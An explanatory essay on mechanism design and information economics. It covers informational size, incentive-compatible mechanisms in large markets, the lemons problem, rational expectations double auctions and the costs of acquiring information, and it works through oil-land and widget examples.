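Suppose a thousand people each own an acre of land that may have oil under it, and a thousand developers each want to buy one. With oil, an acre is worth $20 to its owner and $23 to a developer. Without oil, it is worth $4 to its owner and $7 to a developer. Either all the land has oil or none of it does, with even odds. Ann, a geologist who owns one acre, knows which, and nobody else has any information. If the price is $22 when she reports oil and $6 when she reports none, she will always report oil. When there is no oil, her lie adds $16 to the price of every acre, although she owns only a thousandth of the land.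 It would add just as much in a market with a million owners.

A mechanism that ignored Ann would do well here. It could set a price of $13.50, above the average value to owners ($12) and below the average value to developers ($15). Ann would keep her acre whenever there was oil, and everyone else would trade. But ignoring her is costly if the best use of the land depends on what she knows. Suppose land without oil is worth $7 to its owners, as farmland, and only $4 to developers. Selling all the land whether or not there was oil would then gain $3 an acre half the time and lose $3 an acre the other half.

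### Informational size

McLean and Postlewaite (2002), in *Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility*, separate an agent's size in information from her size in trade. In their model there is an unobserved state, such as whether the land has oil, and each agent receives a signal about it. Let π(*t*, *t*₋ᵢ) be the probabilities of the states given agent *i*'s signal *t* and everyone else's signals *t*₋ᵢ. Her *informational size* is the largest value, over all true signals *t* and false reports *t*′, of

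the smallest ε for which P( ‖π(*t*, *t*₋ᵢ) − π(*t*′, *t*₋ᵢ)‖ > ε | *t* ) ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ adds up the changes in the probabilities of all the states. An agent is informationally small if a lie is unlikely to change the best estimate of the state by much when the others are honest. What she owns and what she wants don't matter.

Ann's informational size is 1, the maximum, and every other owner's is 0. Now suppose that Ann is not a geologist and that each owner has a survey that is right with a fixed probability. The surveys' errors are independent given the state.

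| Owners | Accuracy of each survey | Informational size of each owner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 0.37 |
| 11 | 80% | 0.12 |
| 101 | 80% | less than 0.000001 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 |

When there are many owners, a single report rarely matters, as in a lopsided election, because each survey tends to be right. An owner can be well informed and still have a small informational size. If three owners each have a 99% accurate survey, any one survey adds little to the other two.

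McLean and Postlewaite's theorem also depends on how much an agent's signal changes her own beliefs. An owner whose 80% accurate survey finds oil thinks oil is 80% likely and expects most other surveys to find it too. If her survey finds none, she thinks oil is 20% likely and expects most others to find none. McLean and Postlewaite measure this variability by the angle between the two sets of beliefs, treated as vectors. The angle is zero if her beliefs are the same whatever her signal.

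### Rewarding agreement with the majority

The land values above come from an example with three sellers and three buyers in the working paper, McLean and Postlewaite (1999). Each seller reports her signal, and the mechanism takes the majority report as the true state. All the goods go to the buyers, and each seller receives a payment that depends on whether she agreed with the majority.

| Majority report | Payment if she agreed | Payment if she disagreed |
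|---|---|---|
| Oil | $22 | $21 |
| No oil | $6 | $5 |

Suppose Ann's survey finds no oil and she considers reporting oil. If the others are evenly split, her lie decides the estimate and raises her payment from $6 to $22. Otherwise it can't change the estimate. She then loses $1 if most of the others report no oil, and gains $1 if most report oil. With three sellers whose surveys have accuracy *q*, her expected gain from lying is

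36*q*(1 − *q*) − 1 dollars.

Honesty is therefore best if the surveys are at least 97.1% accurate. At 99%, the lie costs her 64 cents on average. At 80%, it gains her $4.76, but with more sellers the gain falls to 17 cents at nine, then becomes a loss of 15 cents at eleven and 60 cents at 101. With 101 sellers, a tie is practically impossible, and given her own survey, the majority is four times as likely to report no oil as oil.

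The penalty for disagreement can also shrink as the market grows. If the surveys are 60% accurate, deterring the lie takes a penalty of about 87 cents with 101 sellers, but less than a millionth of a cent with 1,001. If Ann's survey did not affect her beliefs, no penalty of this kind would work, because she would expect both possible reports to be equally likely to match the majority.

The general theorem has the same structure. For any ε there is a δ such that a suitable mechanism exists if every agent's informational size is at most δ times the variability of each agent's beliefs, and so is the uncertainty about the state that would remain if everybody's signals were public. The mechanism makes honesty a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, leaves nobody worse off than without trade, and comes within ε of efficiency. McLean and Postlewaite don't assume that utility is linear in money, and their mechanism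 needs no outside funds. It starts from an efficient allocation for the estimated state, then withholds from each agent a small amount that depends on how well her report fits the estimate.

When the reports don't point clearly to any state, everyone keeps what they started with. The oil market would need such a rule too. If eleven owners have surveys that are 80% accurate and their reports split six to five in favour of oil, an acre is worth only $19.80 on average to a developer, who would not want to pay $22 for it.

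*Informational Size and Incentive Compatibility with Aggregate Uncertainty* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2003) extends the theorem to cases where the state stays uncertain even if all the signals are known. Suppose three agents always receive the same signal, which puts the probability of oil at either 30% or 70%. A mechanism can treat these two probabilities as if they were the states, since nobody could learn more.

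An agent's signal can help a designer even if the agent learns nothing about the state from it. In another of McLean and Postlewaite's examples, each of four agents sees *a* or *b*. In one state, either all four see *a*, with probability 1/3, or exactly one does. In the other state, the letters are swapped. One signal leaves the two states equally likely, although all four together reveal the state. But an agent's signal changes what she expects the others to have seen. If the designer penalizes everyone unless all four reports agree, an honest agent avoids the penalty with probability 1/3 and a liar with probability 1/6.

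Rewarding agreement has the drawback of creating other equilibria. If all the owners always report oil, each receives $22, and none of them gains by being the only honest one. The theorem guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that agents will choose it. McLean and Postlewaite also caution that we can learn little about how an ordinary anonymous market would perform from a mechanism built for one information structure. They assume finitely many signals. If signals vary continuously, neighbouring ones lead to almost the same beliefs, so small lies are hard to deter.

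But informational smallness isn't always necessary. If Ann is a geologist again and the other owners have 80% accurate surveys, her report alone is enough to identify the state, so her informational size is 1 however large the market is. The mechanism can still ignore her and rely on the surveys.

The same approach works for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction by charging each agent for the loss that her presence causes the others. When values are interdependent, honesty may no longer be optimal under this mechanism. McLean and Postlewaite (2002) show in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations* that small changes to the payments make honesty optimal again if agents are informationally small.

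### Information that nobody else has

Gul and Postlewaite had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier, in *Asymptotic Efficiency in Large Exchange Economies With Asymmetric Information* (1992), for economies that grow by replication. Types in each copy of the economy are independent of those in other copies, and an agent's type can affect what goods are worth to others only within her own copy. As the number of copies grows, her information matters to a vanishing share of traders, so it has little effect on the total demand for any good. Gul and Postlewaite give conditions under which some allocation is then nearly efficient, leaves nobody worse off than without trade, and gives nobody a reason to lie. They require an agent's own type to affect her utility, which excludes the oil example. McLean and Postlewaite cover that case but exclude differences in private taste.

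Gul and Postlewaite also examine how far their theorem applies to George Akerlof's "lemons" problem, in which sellers of used cars know more than buyers. If the acres in the example are replaced with cars, half are good, worth $20 to their owners and $23 to buyers, and the rest are bad, worth $4 to their owners and $7 to buyers. Each owner knows the quality of her own car and nobody else has any signal about it, so other owners' reports can't expose a lie, however many owners there are.

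Suppose that a mechanism sells every bad car and a share *s* of the good ones. Owners of good cars must get at least $20 per sale. The owner of a bad car could claim that it is good and make an average profit of at least 16*s* dollars, so she must make at least that much by reporting honestly. With equal numbers of good and bad cars, the gains from trade are 3*s* + 3 dollars for each pair, and no outsider adds money. So 16*s* can't exceed 3*s* + 3, and at most 3/13 of the good cars, or 23%, can be sold. This limit is the same for any number of cars. In the oil market, by contrast, the owners all have evidence about the same fact.

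### Markets that reveal what traders know

Real markets rarely pay people for agreeing with the majority. In *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies*, McLean, Peck and Postlewaite (2005) give an example in which an ordinary market makes honesty optimal without such payments. Each producer makes one widget, of type 1 or type 2. Consumers value type 1 at $25 in state 1 and type 2 at $10 in state 2, and a widget of the wrong type is worthless. The states are equally likely, and each producer has an independent signal of the state that is 80% accurate. Consumers can't see the signals, but they infer what they can about the state from how many widgets of each type are for sale.

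Suppose a producer's signal indicates state 2, and every other producer makes the type that matches their own signal. If she also follows her signal, she expects a price of $8, whatever the size of the market. If she makes type 1 instead, consumers take this as evidence for state 1 and pay more for it.

| Producers | Expected price if she makes type 2 | Expected price if she makes type 1 |
|---|---|---|
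| 1 | $8.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | $8.00 | $16.03 |
| 4 | $8.00 | $11.01 |
| 6 | $8.00 | $8.42 |
| 7 | $8.00 | $7.58 |
| Very many | $8.00 | $5.00 |

Seven producers are enough to make honesty optimal. The market needs no special penalty because a producer who misrepresents her signal is left with a widget she expects consumers not to want. In Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava's earlier model, from *Private information in large economies* (1986), other traders eventually duplicate each agent's information exactly. In this market, each signal always adds some information, but the amount becomes negligible.

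As with the majority mechanism, there are other equilibria. McLean and colleagues note that producers may all make the same type whatever their signals. For example, everyone makes type 1, and consumers who saw a type 2 widget would still believe that the state is 1 and pay nothing for it. Consumers then learn nothing about the state from the market, however many producers there are.

The honest outcome resembles a *rational expectations equilibrium*, in which traders learn what they can from the price before deciding whether to trade at it. The equilibrium is *fully revealing* if the price reflects everything that traders know between them. Economists have long puzzled over how traders' information gets into the price if they all take the price as given and learn from it.

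Reny and Perry (2006) answer with a double auction in *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, where traders must bid before they see the price. In their example, half of a continuum of traders own one unit each and the other half want one. The state ω is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each trader's signal *x* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and ω. A unit is worth *x* + ω to a trader with signal *x*. In equilibrium each trader bids 3*x*, and the price is the median bid, 3ω/2.

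If ω is 0.8, the price is 1.2. A trader with a signal of 0.5 bids 1.5 and ends up with a unit worth 1.3 to her. A trader with a signal of 0.3 bids 0.9 and ends up without a unit, which would have been worth 1.1 to her. Neither would want to change her bid after learning the state. A trader with signal *x* bids 3*x*, which is what a unit would be worth to her if her signal were the median, since ω would then be 2*x* and her value *x* + 2*x*. Traders therefore allow for what the price will reveal without having seen it.

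Reny and Perry prove that a large finite double auction has an equilibrium close to this one. It is almost efficient, and its price reveals almost all the traders' information. They assume that each trader wants at most one unit and that traders' signals are independent given the state. A higher signal must be good news about the state, and it must raise the trader's own value at least slightly even when the state is known. Bids must be multiples of some small unit, and the result holds for generic preferences. The theorem doesn't cover every equilibrium, and an equilibrium without trade always exists. The theorem also gives no figure for how many traders are needed.

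Calculations by Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018) in *Price Discovery* suggest that the number can be small. In their example, traders have noisy signals of their own values, which typically differ between traders by about 1. Buyers shade their bids partly to lower the price, and this part of the shading falls from 0.72 with four buyers and two sellers to 0.08 with 32 buyers and 16 sellers. They prove that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the market if suitable equilibria exist. They support the corresponding rate for the bids themselves only with computations.

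The result also extends to bidders who want several units. In *Efficiency and information aggregation in large uniform-price auctions*, Bodoh-Creed (2013) allows arbitrary preferences over quantities and shows that a continuum economy approximates the equilibria of large uniform-price auctions with interdependent values. These auctions are approximately efficient, and the price comes to reflect the bidders' information. Demand reduction therefore becomes unimportant under these conditions too.

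A designer can make honesty exactly optimal instead. As in Córdoba and Hammond's two-group scheme, the mechanism in Kojima and Yamashita's (2017) *Double auction with interdependent values* sets each group's reference price using only the other groups' reports. With interdependent values, a seller could also be tempted to exaggerate the quality of the goods so that buyers in her group want more of them. The mechanism therefore determines which buyers in a group are willing to trade without using the reports of that group's sellers, and vice versa. Honesty is then optimal ex post for each trader if the others are honest, and nobody loses by taking part.

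The mechanism is asymptotically efficient if everyone is informationally small, meaning that each trader's type changes anyone else's value by at most a constant divided by the number of traders. Types must also be one-dimensional, and the designer must know how values depend on them. The number of groups has to grow with the market, so that leaving out any one group loses little information. But it has to grow more slowly than the fifth root of the market size, so that few trades between groups are lost. With 100,000 traders on each side, the fifth root is only 10. The organiser may also have a surplus per trader that doesn't shrink as the market grows, and has to give the surplus to someone whose report can't affect the result.

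Differences between traders can prevent an auction from reaching the efficient outcome. Suppose the efficient price of an item is $1 in bad times and $2 in good times, and that Carla values the item at nothing in bad times and $3 in good times. She should buy only when the price is $2, but any bid that wins at $2 also wins at $1. In *Strategic Foundations of Efficient Rational Expectations*, Barelli, Govindan and Wilson prove that a class of mechanisms that includes auctions can match the rational expectations outcome if and only if the efficient allocation satisfies a monotonicity condition, which limits how different the kinds of traders can be. According to their earlier working paper (2022), auctions with finitely many traders approximate the outcome when a condition of this kind holds.

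### Why pay for information that hardly matters?

All these results assume that agents get their signals for free. If information costs money, informational smallness becomes a problem. In a large oil market with a $1 penalty for disagreement, an owner without a survey matches the majority half the time, and one with an 80% accurate survey matches it 80% of the time, so the survey is worth 30 cents to her. If the designer cuts the penalty to the millionth of a cent needed to keep owners honest, no owner will pay for a survey, and none will have any information to report.

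The designer can avoid this by keeping the penalty high enough to cover the cost, at least for enough owners to estimate the state. An ordinary auction has no such payments. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out around 1980 that if prices fully reflected information, nobody would pay to acquire it, so prices would have no information to reflect.

Jackson (1998), in *Efficiency and Information Aggregation in Auctions with Costly Information*, proves a version of the paradox for uniform-price auctions of any size. The objects are identical and have the same value to every bidder. This value lies between 0 and 1, and a signal about it costs *c*. If any bidder buys a signal with positive probability, the price must differ from the value by more than *c*/2 with probability at least *c*/(2 − *c*).

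The proof takes a few lines. At best, a signal lets a bidder buy exactly when the value exceeds the price. Let *r* be the probability that the two differ by more than *c*/2. She then gains at most 1 with probability *r* and at most *c*/2 otherwise. She won't pay *c* for the signal unless

*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*/2 ≥ *c*,

which rearranges to *r* ≥ *c*/(2 − *c*). If nobody buys a signal, the price can't follow the value either. Adding bidders doesn't help, because the bound doesn't depend on their number.

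The bound is weak when information is cheap. If a signal costs 0.02, the bound requires only that the price be off by more than 0.01 about 1% of the time. Jackson's result rules out convergence to a perfectly informative price, but it allows a price that is usually very close to correct.

The effect on who gets the objects is milder. Jackson also considers bidders whose values have both a private and a common part. If every object went to the right bidder, the allocation would depend almost entirely on the private parts. A signal about the common part would then hardly affect a bidder's chance of winning or her expected payment, so nobody would buy one. This argument covers a wide class of mechanisms, but the share of objects allocated correctly can still approach one as long as the share of bidders who buy signals goes to zero. Jackson constructs a simple mechanism that achieves this. Wolfgang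 Pesendorfer and Jeroen Swinkels had shown that a uniform-price auction also allocates efficiently in the limit when information is costly, if it has a symmetric equilibrium, but Jackson found simple examples without one.

Costs may also lead each trader to gather less information as the market grows. Tunca (2004), in *Information Precision and Asymptotic Efficiency of Industrial Markets*, studies how the outcome depends on how fast the precision of each trader's information falls. In the limit, the market is fully efficient when the total precision is high. Adding traders doesn't guarantee high total precision, because the total stays the same if the number of traders doubles and each one's information becomes half as precise.

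*On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) avoids the paradox by considering traders whose valuations are correlated but not identical. The price can reveal the average valuation, but a trader still needs her own signal to learn how hers differs from it. Suppose valuations have a standard deviation of $10. If their correlation is 0.5, a trader who knows the average is still uncertain about her own valuation by about $7, so a signal may be worth buying. If the correlation is 0.99, she is uncertain by only about $1. Accordingly, Vives finds that traders have an incentive to acquire information only if the correlation is not too large.
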